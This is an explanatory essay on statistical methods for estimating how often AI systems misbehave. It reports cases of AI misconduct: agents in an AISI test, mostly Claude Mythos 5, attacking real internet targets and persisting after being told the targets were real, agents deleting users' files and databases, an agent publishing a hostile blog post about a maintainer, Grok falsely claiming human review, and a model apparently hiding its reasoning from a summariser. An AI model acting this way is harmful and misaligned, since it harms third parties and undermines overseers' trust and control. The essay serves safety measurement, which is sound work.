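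Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out conversations where the problem was very unlikely to arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. The vulnerability figure is several times OpenAI's shares, but the two companies' figures aren't comparable because Anthropic counted conversations while OpenAI counted users and messages, and because Anthropic's category includes abuse and financial collapse as well as suicidal thoughts.

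Sharma and colleagues checked both stages against human labels. The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so it probably lowered the rates only slightly. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this is a weak check on the severe category because a moderate conversation rated severe still counts as agreement. About 1,140 conversations received a severe rating for distorted beliefs, and the study's analysis of moderate and severe cases covers 7,200, which leaves about 6,060 rated moderate. If half of the severe ratings should have been moderate, the true severe rate would be 0.038%, yet Opus would have misjudged only about 9% of the truly moderate conversations.

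The published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The rate of conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief is 0.048%, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates. They also think this rate is probably a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice often don't come back to mention it.

They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. They justify the 100 million with ChatGPT's user numbers, but the rate comes from Claude. They expect rates to vary substantially between companies, because the models behave differently and attract different users. The mix of topics alone could make a large difference. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under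 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of Claude's traffic.

The study also found that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from those months that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain all of the increase, since the rates also rose within those topics.

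But the people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users will rate a conversation to complain that the model got something wrong. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 400 with such complaints and 10 others, or 1%, that are disempowering. If better models cut the complaints to 150 and nothing else changes, the same 10 conversations make up 1.3% of the remaining 750. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

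## Estimating a rate from a few events or none

Anthropic had 1.5 million conversations to analyse, so even a rate of 0.048% gave it about 700 cases. Tests of AI agents are much smaller because a single run can take hours or days, so the behaviour may occur only a few times or not at all. For example, *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 test runs in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people.

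### The test and the search for cases

AISI tested seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent tries to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the classifiers that developers use to block cyberattacks. The public can't use the models in this form. The agents had no specific instruction to keep their actions off the open internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits.

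On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test systems. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour, then searched the transcripts of all 122 using an automated scan and expert review. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with restricted access, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

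Because staff searched every run, the count has a known denominator, unlike a collection of incident reports. The count is still a minimum, since the search may have missed some cases. If the search caught 80% of the affected runs, the true number would be 12 or 13 instead of 10.

The public also heard about this evaluation because something went wrong in it. If AISI had run 100 evaluations of this size and only this one contained such actions, the rate across all of them would be 10 in 12,200, or 0.08%. AISI says it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have overlooked, which would help correct for this selection bias.

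### Nineteen actions or ten runs

The same result can be given as 0.16 actions per run or as 8.2% of runs with at least one action. The choice of unit changes both the figure and its margin of error, as it does with users and messages in OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.

The textbook 95% interval for the share of runs is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. This gives 3.3% to 13.1%. The method works badly with few events. For one affected run in 35, the interval starts at minus 2.7%, and for no affected runs it has zero width, as if the rate were known exactly.

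The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It includes every true rate *r* that would make the observed share *p* unsurprising in *n* runs:

|p − r| ≤ 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

With 10 affected runs in 122, the interval is 4.5% to 14.4%. It is wide, but it excludes a rate of 1% under these test conditions if the runs are independent.

The 19 actions are not independent. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned action often takes more to carry out the same plan. AISI says that the actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the most serious case lasting 34.5 hours.

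The 17 actions came from nine of the Mythos 5 runs. Treating them as independent would give an interval of about 0.09 to 0.24 actions per run, which is too narrow because some runs produced several. If the actions were spread as evenly as possible over the nine runs, the standard error would be about 1.3 times as large as with independent actions. If one run had nine actions and the other eight had one each, it would be 2.2 times as large.

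Counting runs removes this problem, but one run can still affect another. AISI found that one agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents discovered and used. Some of the ten runs might therefore have had no incident if an earlier run had had none. If such links made the 122 runs equivalent to 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

### Comparing the models

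Mythos 5 took 8.5 times as many actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also had more runs. AISI gives the number of runs for both models. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's investigation also found nine affected runs.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Share of runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
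| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 19 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The comparison would mean very little without the numbers of runs. If AISI had run GPT-5.6 Sol only four times, one affected run would have given it a rate of 25%, higher than Mythos 5's. With the actual numbers, if the two models had the same rate and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to such actions in this test, though the evidence is weaker because agents left material for each other.

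The evidence on the other five models is much weaker. If the 44 runs were split roughly evenly among them, each had about nine. A model that took unsanctioned actions as often as Mythos 5 would still have a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs.

The overall 8.2% also depends on how often AISI ran each model, since Mythos 5 accounted for more than a third of the runs. If all seven models had the same number of runs and the rates in the table held, the overall share would be 3.4%.

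### What no events would show

Suppose that AISI had found nothing in any of the 122 runs. The true rate could still be well above zero. If a behaviour occurs in a share *r* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 122 runs produce no events, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 2.4%. (A two-sided 95% interval would reach about 3%, because it allows for errors in both directions.) For n runs with no events, the one-sided bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level, a developer therefore needs about 30,000 runs with no events.

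A small test will usually miss rare behaviour. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one event in 122 runs is 1 − 0.999^122, or about 11%. At that rate, the behaviour would still occur about 1,000 times in a million runs.

These bounds assume that somebody notices every event. If the search misses some, the analyst has to divide the bound by the search's sensitivity, as with the ordering agent's gate:

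| Clean runs | Bound if the search catches every case | Half of cases | One case in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.020% | 0.050% |

With the low sensitivity in the last column, a developer would need 150,000 clean runs to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. Sensitivity is hard to estimate when there are no confirmed examples of the behaviour, as with deception. False alarms matter less here, as long as a person checks every alarm. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 30,000 runs would produce about 300 false alarms.

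Repeating one task many times doesn't give the same assurance as testing many tasks. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 always triggers the behaviour and the others never do. The bound on the rate then depends on the number of tasks tested, not the number of runs. A developer who runs 100 randomly chosen tasks 300 times each has 30,000 runs, but a 90% chance of choosing no task that triggers the behaviour. If that happens and they calculate the bound from the number of runs, they will report a rate below 1 in 10,000 when the true rate is ten times higher.

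### Importance sampling and activation extrapolation

If each run takes ten hours, 30,000 runs take 34 years of machine time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a rate without waiting for the behaviour to occur naturally.

One of these is *importance sampling*, an old statistical technique. The researcher samples from a modified distribution in which the behaviour is more common, then weights each case to undo the change, as Pinterest does when it oversamples risky items:

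estimate = average of (1 if the behaviour occurs, otherwise 0) × (original probability of the case / modified probability of the case)

For example, a behaviour might have a true probability of one in a million but occur in one of every ten samples from the modified distribution. In 1,000 of these samples, the researcher finds about 100 cases. If each case is 100,000 times more likely under the modified distribution than under the original, it gets a weight of 1/100,000, and the estimate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million.

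Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with a technique that doesn't need any examples of the behaviour. They used small models and a simple target, the probability that a random input makes the model choose a particular next token. Their importance sampling methods searched for inputs that produce the token. If such inputs are very hard to find, the search finds none and the estimate is likely to be zero, even though the true probability isn't.

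*Activation extrapolation* starts from ordinary inputs instead. The researcher fits a distribution to the model's activations and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target token. Wu and Hilton's version splits each activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so 1,000 inputs give a million combinations. Some of these may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did.

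The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, points out that the calculation only guarantees that the parts are uncorrelated. They can still depend on each other in the extreme cases that matter. Recombining them overstates the token's probability if the parts needed to produce it rarely occur together, and understates it if they tend to occur together.

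In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was the more accurate of the two methods, and both did better than plain sampling. That ranking may not hold for dangerous behaviour, because a target token is simple to define and search for, whereas a developer may not know what kind of input would lead an agent to attack a real organisation.

### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how a model would behave over far more queries than anyone could test. They start with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single response to it shows the target behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer 999,999 times out of a million looks harmless in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability shows that it is riskier than others. For a specific harmful reply, a researcher can calculate this probability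 from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the model to write the reply.

The researcher ranks the queries by elicitation probability and looks only at the highest. Statistical theory suggests that the largest values in many kinds of sample follow one of a few standard patterns, called extreme-value distributions. Engineers use them to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues fit such a distribution to the highest probabilities and extrapolate to the number of queries expected in deployment. In their fit, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in queries.

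For example, suppose that the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in a million. The exponent has gone from −9 to −6, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase:

| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
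| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no harmful replies, yet the forecast suggests that a million queries would include one that produces the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the figure in the last row would be about 1 in 7. A real forecast uses more than two points but still depends on a few extreme queries.

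Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts predicted several kinds of undesirable behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as the forecasts were based on. This doesn't guarantee that a forecast will hold when extrapolated another thousandfold, and the researchers suggest adding uncertainty estimates and testing the fit for each forecast.

The method also assumes that future queries will resemble those in the evaluation. Jones and colleagues hope that developers can meet this assumption with data from past usage or a small beta test. It is less likely to hold for agents, whose tasks and tools change quickly. AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. A forecast based on the older models' runs could have been wrong for the same reason.

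Developers often search for the worst query instead. Jones and colleagues note that this search can find cases too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. Such a search helps developers find and fix failures, but doesn't show how often they occur.

### Newer methods for long answers and agents

Several 2026 papers adapt these methods to more realistic behaviour. One of these, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applies importance sampling to the answers a model might give to one fixed query. The method steers the model, changing its activations as it writes, to create an unsafe version. It samples answers from the unsafe version, has a judge mark the harmful ones, and weights those by how likely the original model was to write them. The resulting probabilities could be inputs to a forecast like Jones and colleagues'.

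The unsafe version must be harmful in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives dangerous medical advice but the unsafe version only writes malware, the estimate will miss the medical advice, and the sample won't show that anything is missing.

Importance sampling also doesn't correct the judge's errors. Its estimate equals, on average, the share of the original model's answers that the judge would flag, so it still needs the usual correction for false alarms.

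*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. It samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the target behaviour. Each partial answer has a weight, so copying the promising ones doesn't inflate the estimate.

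A simplified example shows why this saves effort. Suppose a behaviour requires three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, so it occurs once in a million runs. A researcher starts 1,000 runs, and about ten complete the first step. The researcher copies each of these 100 times, gives every copy a hundredth of the original's weight, and continues them. About ten of the 1,000 copies complete the second step, and the researcher copies those in the same way for the third. The 3,000 partial runs give an estimate of about one in a million, with a standard error of a little over half that value. Plain sampling would need about three million full runs for similar precision.

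The method depends on recognising which partial runs are promising. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which is motivated by models that act as agents, explains why this is difficult. The ideal score for a partial run is the probability that it will end in the target behaviour, but before the run starts, that probability is the rate the researcher is trying to estimate. It is also hard to train a model to predict this probability, because ordinary runs contain so few examples of the behaviour. The paper therefore uses a rougher signal to guide the search and keeps it separate from the definition of the behaviour.

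Another problem is that a researcher who copies a half-finished agent run has to copy its surroundings too. That is possible in a simulated network, but nobody can copy the live internet or the people on it. Researchers could have used this kind of method to estimate how often agents attempt something similar inside a closed simulation, but not how often they would do it in the conditions of AISI's test.

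Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. They distinguish estimating how often a rare event occurs from exploring what such events look like. Exploration may be more useful at first for a developer who has never seen the behaviour, because a rate of one in a million means little until somebody has checked that the cases counted actually show the behaviour.

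### Test conditions and ordinary use

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and according to Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5*, AISI describes the figure as a count, not a rate. The 8.2% applies to difficult hacking challenges with internet access, no classifiers and, in some runs, a faulty prompt. Willison was not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets in those conditions. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic claims that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour.

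The agents may also have thought that the targets were part of the exercise. AISI's early analysis found mixed evidence of this. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that AISI's later investigation found that Mythos 5's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated. Like other signs that a model recognises a test, this makes its behaviour a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere, because a model that attacks when it believes nobody can be hurt might behave well in ordinary work.

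That explanation is incomplete, because Kumari also reports that Mythos 5 continued even after being told that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. The faulty prompt doesn't explain every case either, because AISI found similar actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

A test can also miss behaviour that appears later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, emerged only in monitored internal use. Anthropic had found it hard to test long runs with network access during the short review before that use. Staff at AI companies and testing institutes also use models with fewer safeguards than the public does, so the conditions of AISI's test are less unusual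 for them. AISI warns of harm from agents in internal or privileged settings.

An estimated rate can depend heavily on which runs are counted, as Anthropic's evaluations show. On 30 July 2026, the company reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Red Sky Alliance puts the number of runs in the company's review at 141,006. If each incident was a single run, the rate is about 1 in 47,000. But Anthropic explains that the models had internet access only by mistake and had been told they had none. Most of the runs presumably had no connection, so the behaviour couldn't have occurred in them. If only 1,000 runs were connected, the rate among those would be 0.3%.

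Anthropic later replayed part of the most serious AISI run to try to separate the model's effect from that of the situation. From one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other Anthropic models. When researchers edited Mythos 5's earlier reasoning to include remarks about the risk to real people, its rate fell to 13%, according to Radar Digital.

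The 83% is the chance of an attack once the agent has reached that point, so it can't be read as a rate for whole runs. To estimate the rate in ordinary use from this route alone, a developer would also have to know how often ordinary runs reach a similar point:

rate = share of runs that reach such a point × chance of an attack from there

If 1 ordinary run in 10,000 reached such a dangerous point, the rate of attacks for a model like Mythos 5 would be about 1 in 12,000 runs. The comparison with the other models has the same limit, because they all continued a transcript that Mythos 5 had written. A model that rarely attacks from that point might reach other dangerous points more often in its own runs.

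The replays are good evidence that Mythos 5 would behave badly again in a very similar situation, and that newer models would do so less often. They don't measure the first factor in the formula. A developer could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of ordinary agent runs for situations in which the agent has failed at its task and could continue by going outside its permitted limits. Such situations are probably far more common than attacks, so a sample of a few thousand runs might be enough to count them.

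## Scheming incidents counted from public posts

AISI knew how many runs it had searched, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people use AI agents in ordinary work. With funding from AISI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched the social network X for posts in which users showed an AI system misbehaving. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, and the monthly count rose almost fivefold.

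That rise is too large for a constant rate of false alarms to explain, but it could have happened without AI systems misbehaving more often per use.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search returned only posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word linked to misbehaviour (such as "lie" or "sabotage") or an expression of alarm (such as "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The researchers wanted transcripts, so they excluded text-only complaints.

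A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to aim for high recall and rate doubtful posts higher. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, read the remaining posts with their images and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Its prompt had the opposite bias, with instructions to choose the lower of two possible scores, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and give zero to any post without a transcript.

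| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Passed the screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.49% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

The last step merged posts about the same event. Software grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that shared a product and a type of action within 60 days. Merging mattered most for one viral story, which accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. In that story, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted a user's emails.

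The merging of posts into incidents was imperfect. The software had combined five posts about Replit, a coding tool, and the researchers split them into five incidents. They described one of the five as a round-up of mistakes by several tools, and two others as later reports of events already in the group. One of those events, the deletion of a company's database, appears to be a case that the press covered in July 2025, before the study period began. Such mistakes probably change the total by only a few incidents, but they show that incidents were counted by the date of the post rather than the date of the event.

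The 698 incidents are also not all cases of scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues count "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes a single action against the user's wishes even if the AI system hides nothing. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. This was hostile and took several steps, but the agent acted publicly rather than covertly.

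### How far the total can be trusted

The scorer gave 5 or more to only 0.49% of the posts it read, so a very small error rate could account for much of the count. If it wrongly gave such a score to 0.25% of the posts, it would produce about 459 false reports, half of the 895. The error rate can't have been much higher than 0.25% throughout the study, because at that rate the 31,159 posts that passed the screen in the first month would have produced 78 false reports, and the researchers found only 65 incidents that month.

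Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked the scorer on 52 posts, chosen to include examples of each behaviour as well as irrelevant posts. Two experts scored every post, and the researchers compared nine language models' scores with the experts' consensus. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and their consensus, the highest of the nine models.

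The paper describes this as better than the agreement between humans, but the comparison favours the model because the consensus was usually the average of two scores, which is less noisy than one person's score. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a third expert as good as the first two should score about 0.76 against their average, so Opus 4.6 did about as well as a human reviewer. The researchers also picked it as the best of nine on the same 52 posts, which tends to inflate the winner's score slightly.

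Good agreement on these posts can't show that the scorer's false-positive rate is a fraction of 1%. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the scorer had flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 5.6%. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.25% would take about 1,200 irrelevant posts with no false alarms, and showing that it is no higher than 0.05% would take about 6,000.

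A much easier check would be to have people read a random 200 of the 895 posts without seeing the scores. They could then estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share that deserved a score of 5. They could still judge only what each post shows, since a reader can't tell from a screenshot what happened before it or whether somebody edited it.

The count also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 have the minimum score of 5, which the scoring guide defines as clear evidence of misbehaviour with some weakness, such as a partial transcript, a minor action or doubts about credibility. A threshold of 6 would leave 182 incidents, and 7 would leave 30. The researchers designed the scores to rank posts for further investigation, so none of these totals is the correct one.

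Errors in the other direction could be just as large. The screen rejected about 3.2 million posts, and if 1 in 10,000 of those described a real incident, it missed about 320. The scorer then rated another 182,525 posts below 5. Its instructions to be conservative make misses likely, and if 1 in 200 of these posts should have scored 5 or higher, it missed about 900 more reports. The total of 698 could therefore be well above or well below the number of genuine incidents among the posts collected.

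### Why the count rose

The researchers compared the first and last 32 days of the study. To see whether people were simply talking more about AI, they also counted posts that passed the screen and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
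| Unique incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

If the scorer's false-positive rate stayed the same, false incidents would grow only as fast as the number of posts it read. Even if all 65 incidents in the first period were false, the same error rate would produce only about 110 false incidents in the last period, leaving more than 200 unexplained. A constant error rate would also hide some of the growth in true incidents. If half of the first 65 were false, true incidents would have risen about eightfold.

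A change of scorer can't explain the rise either, because Opus 4.6 scored the posts from every month. What remains is easier to see if the count is written as a product:

incidents counted = uses of AI × misbehaviour per use × share posted with evidence × share the pipeline catches + false alarms

Growth in any of these terms raises the count. If people used agents 2.5 times as much and became twice as likely to post a screenshot when something went wrong, the count would rise fivefold even if misbehaviour per use stayed the same.

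The most obvious possible explanation is increased use. Several widely used agents and models came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November and new versions of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude in February. The type of product also matters. A chatbot with no access to files can't delete them, so this kind of misbehaviour becomes more common when users move from chatbots to agents, even if the underlying model follows instructions just as well.

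The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The study averaged 2.0 incidents a day in the first period, 3.6 in the middle 88 days and 10.0 in the last period, so much of the rise came late. New agents arrived in February, but the matplotlib story appeared that month too, and a widely shared story can prompt other users to post their own.

The count would rise in the same way if users who used to post only complaints began attaching transcripts, because the pipeline excludes complaints without them. The number of posts that pass the screen might barely change, since most of those posts are about something else.

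The scorer's false-positive rate may also have risen because the mixture of posts changed. Screenshots of agents making ordinary mistakes are hard for this scorer to classify correctly, since a deleted folder looks much the same whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or ignored it. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags 2% of posts about agents and 0.1% of other posts. If agents' share of the posts rose from about 6% to 26%, false alarms alone would reproduce both the 65 and the 319. The 2% rate is probably too high, but a smaller shift of the same kind could account for part of the rise.

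The remaining possibility is that AI systems misbehave more often per use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as a possible cause, along with more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting. They say further work is needed to identify which of these mattered, and that their method can't reliably track changes in models' propensity to scheme. They don't discuss a change in the scorer's error rate.

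The paper's two comparison series rule out fewer explanations for the rising count than the paper suggests. They make it very unlikely that the count rose only because people complained more about AI in general. But users who post screenshots of misbehaving agents are a small part of both series, so that group could have grown fivefold while the wider discussion grew by 30% or 70%.

The paper's regression has the same limitation. It estimates that daily incidents grew by about 47% a month, or about 27% after adjusting for the volume of both kinds of post. The remaining trend is statistically significant, which is good evidence that the count grew faster than the discussion of AI, but the regression can't distinguish wider use of agents from worse behaviour. A more useful comparison would be the number of posts that show an agent's transcript for any reason, including to praise the agent.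 If these also rose fivefold, more use or more sharing would be enough to explain the result.

### What single cases can establish

Shaffer Shane and colleagues have a good reply to much of this, because one of their aims is to find "real-world proofs of existence", cases showing that a behaviour seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. One genuine case is enough to show that, however many other uses went well. Critics of scheming research had argued that artificial tests encourage models to misbehave, an objection that can be answered with examples from real work but not with more tests.

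The value of such a case depends on how well somebody has verified it. The matplotlib case is unusually strong because the maintainer documented it himself and the agent's owner published the agent's instructions, which had not told it to retaliate. The researchers regard links to shared chats as impossible to fake, but screenshots are easier to edit. The researchers couldn't authenticate one of their most unusual examples, a screenshot in which Claude seems to hide its reasoning from a second model that summarises that reasoning for users.

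Many of the examples also rely on the AI system's own confession. Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, told a user for months that a human team was reviewing edits the user had made to an online encyclopedia. When challenged, it admitted that no such review existed. The false statements are on record, but the admission is weaker evidence of an intent to deceive, because a chatbot may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true. The researchers say that misunderstood instructions could explain the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases, better than scheming does.

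A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. The study found no cases of sandbagging or of a model pretending to share its developers' values. The researchers thought this was because both behaviours are tied to tests or training. The study also found no clear cases of reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer, perhaps because users would struggle to notice such reasoning.

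The researchers compare their method with the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients in the UK can report side effects of medicines. The regulator can't verify every report, but the reports help it decide what to investigate. The comparison is a fair defence of collecting posts, but it offers less support for the trend, because a rise in reports about a medicine might only mean that more people take it. The regulator can compare reports with the number of prescriptions, but the researchers had no equivalent figure for AI agents.

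### News reports and incident databases

Press coverage often reported the count as a rate. Common Dreams, a US news site, said that AI models were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quoted the Guardian's description of a "five-fold rise in misbehavior". Both statements describe what the AI systems did, but the study counted suitable posts.

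Databases built from news stories tend to miss minor incidents, because journalists prefer stories that are new, emotional or involve serious harm. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a test file is unlikely to appear. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had collected. The database also covers much more than misbehaving models. Entry 1697, shown on its front page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), concerns a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Because a person misused the system, the case provides no evidence about scheming.

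What counts as one incident also varies between databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into events. In *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), the monitor classified coverage of the entire study as one "AI incident". An analyst combining entries from different databases could count the same events as 698 incidents or as one.

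The OECD monitor does at least have a denominator, which is all AI news. According to the OECD, AI incidents have received more media attention lately but make up a smaller share of that news, because AI news overall grew faster. Neither trend measures how often AI systems misbehave, since the amount of news about AI is a poor proxy for how much AI is used.

The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* rates each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much concealment it attempted. In 25 cases the agent did some of both. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and the catalogue concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is true of the cases listed, but an agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to be included.

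Better classification can remove some errors from such collections. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared an expert ranking of security risks with 6,639 publicly reported incidents, which three language models had sorted into categories. Human checks found that the precision of this sorting ranged from 93% in the best categories to 13% in the worst, so a raw count could be nearly right for one risk and mostly wrong for another.

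Lambros and Wilson used 1,200 incidents that a person had labelled to adjust each count for precision and missed cases. The adjusted ranking still agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. They recommend caution because public databases miss more incidents of some kinds than of others, which no classifier can fix. The final list gives the incident data a weight of one quarter and the expert vote three quarters. A similar human check of the posts on X would improve the count of 698, but it wouldn't show how many incidents nobody posted about.

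### The "record" count of July 2026

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 158 incidents for June 2026, 306 for July and 1,664 for the year so far. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) presented July as a record. The OECD's monitor logged the record as another single event, under the title *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

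The earlier study counted 319 incidents in its last 32 days, or 10.0 a day, compared with 9.9 a day in July. Those 32 days ran from 9 February to 12 March, so July may still be a record for a calendar month. But if the observatory kept the same method, the daily count had returned to about its level of five months before. If growth had continued at the study's rate of 47% a month, July would have had about 1,900 incidents.

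June was also a low starting point. July was 94% above June, but if the 1,664 incidents cover January to July, it was only about 28% above the January to May average of 240 a month. The rise from June to July is too large to be chance if the incidents are independent, but comparing July with a single quiet month exaggerates the longer trend.

At least two events could have raised the July count without any general change in behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several developers complained that it had deleted their files. If that model did this more often than its predecessors, the July count reflects worse behaviour by one popular product. Publicity is another possible cause. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes how stories of AI agents launching attacks dominated technology news after an OpenAI system broke into another company's server in July. Users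 who had read those stories may have been quicker to post about their own experiences.

Daily counts for each product would help to show whether a rise in reported incidents came from a product or from greater public attention. A jump on the day of a release, only in posts about that product, would suggest that the product was the cause, while a jump across all products after a major news story would suggest that attention was.

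Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) notes that software developers posted most of the year's incidents and that the observatory believes its figures are too low. The number of incidents is very plausibly too low, since most people who have trouble with an agent never post about it on X. An undercount would not distort the trend if people posted a constant share of incidents, but nobody has measured whether they do.

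### From a count to a rate

Calculating a rate requires a measure of use, such as the number of agent sessions each month for each product. If sessions had grown from 10 million in the study's first period to 60 million in its last, posted incidents would have fallen from 6.5 to 5.3 per million sessions, even though the count rose almost fivefold. AI companies have session counts, and publishing them would cost far less than any new monitoring.

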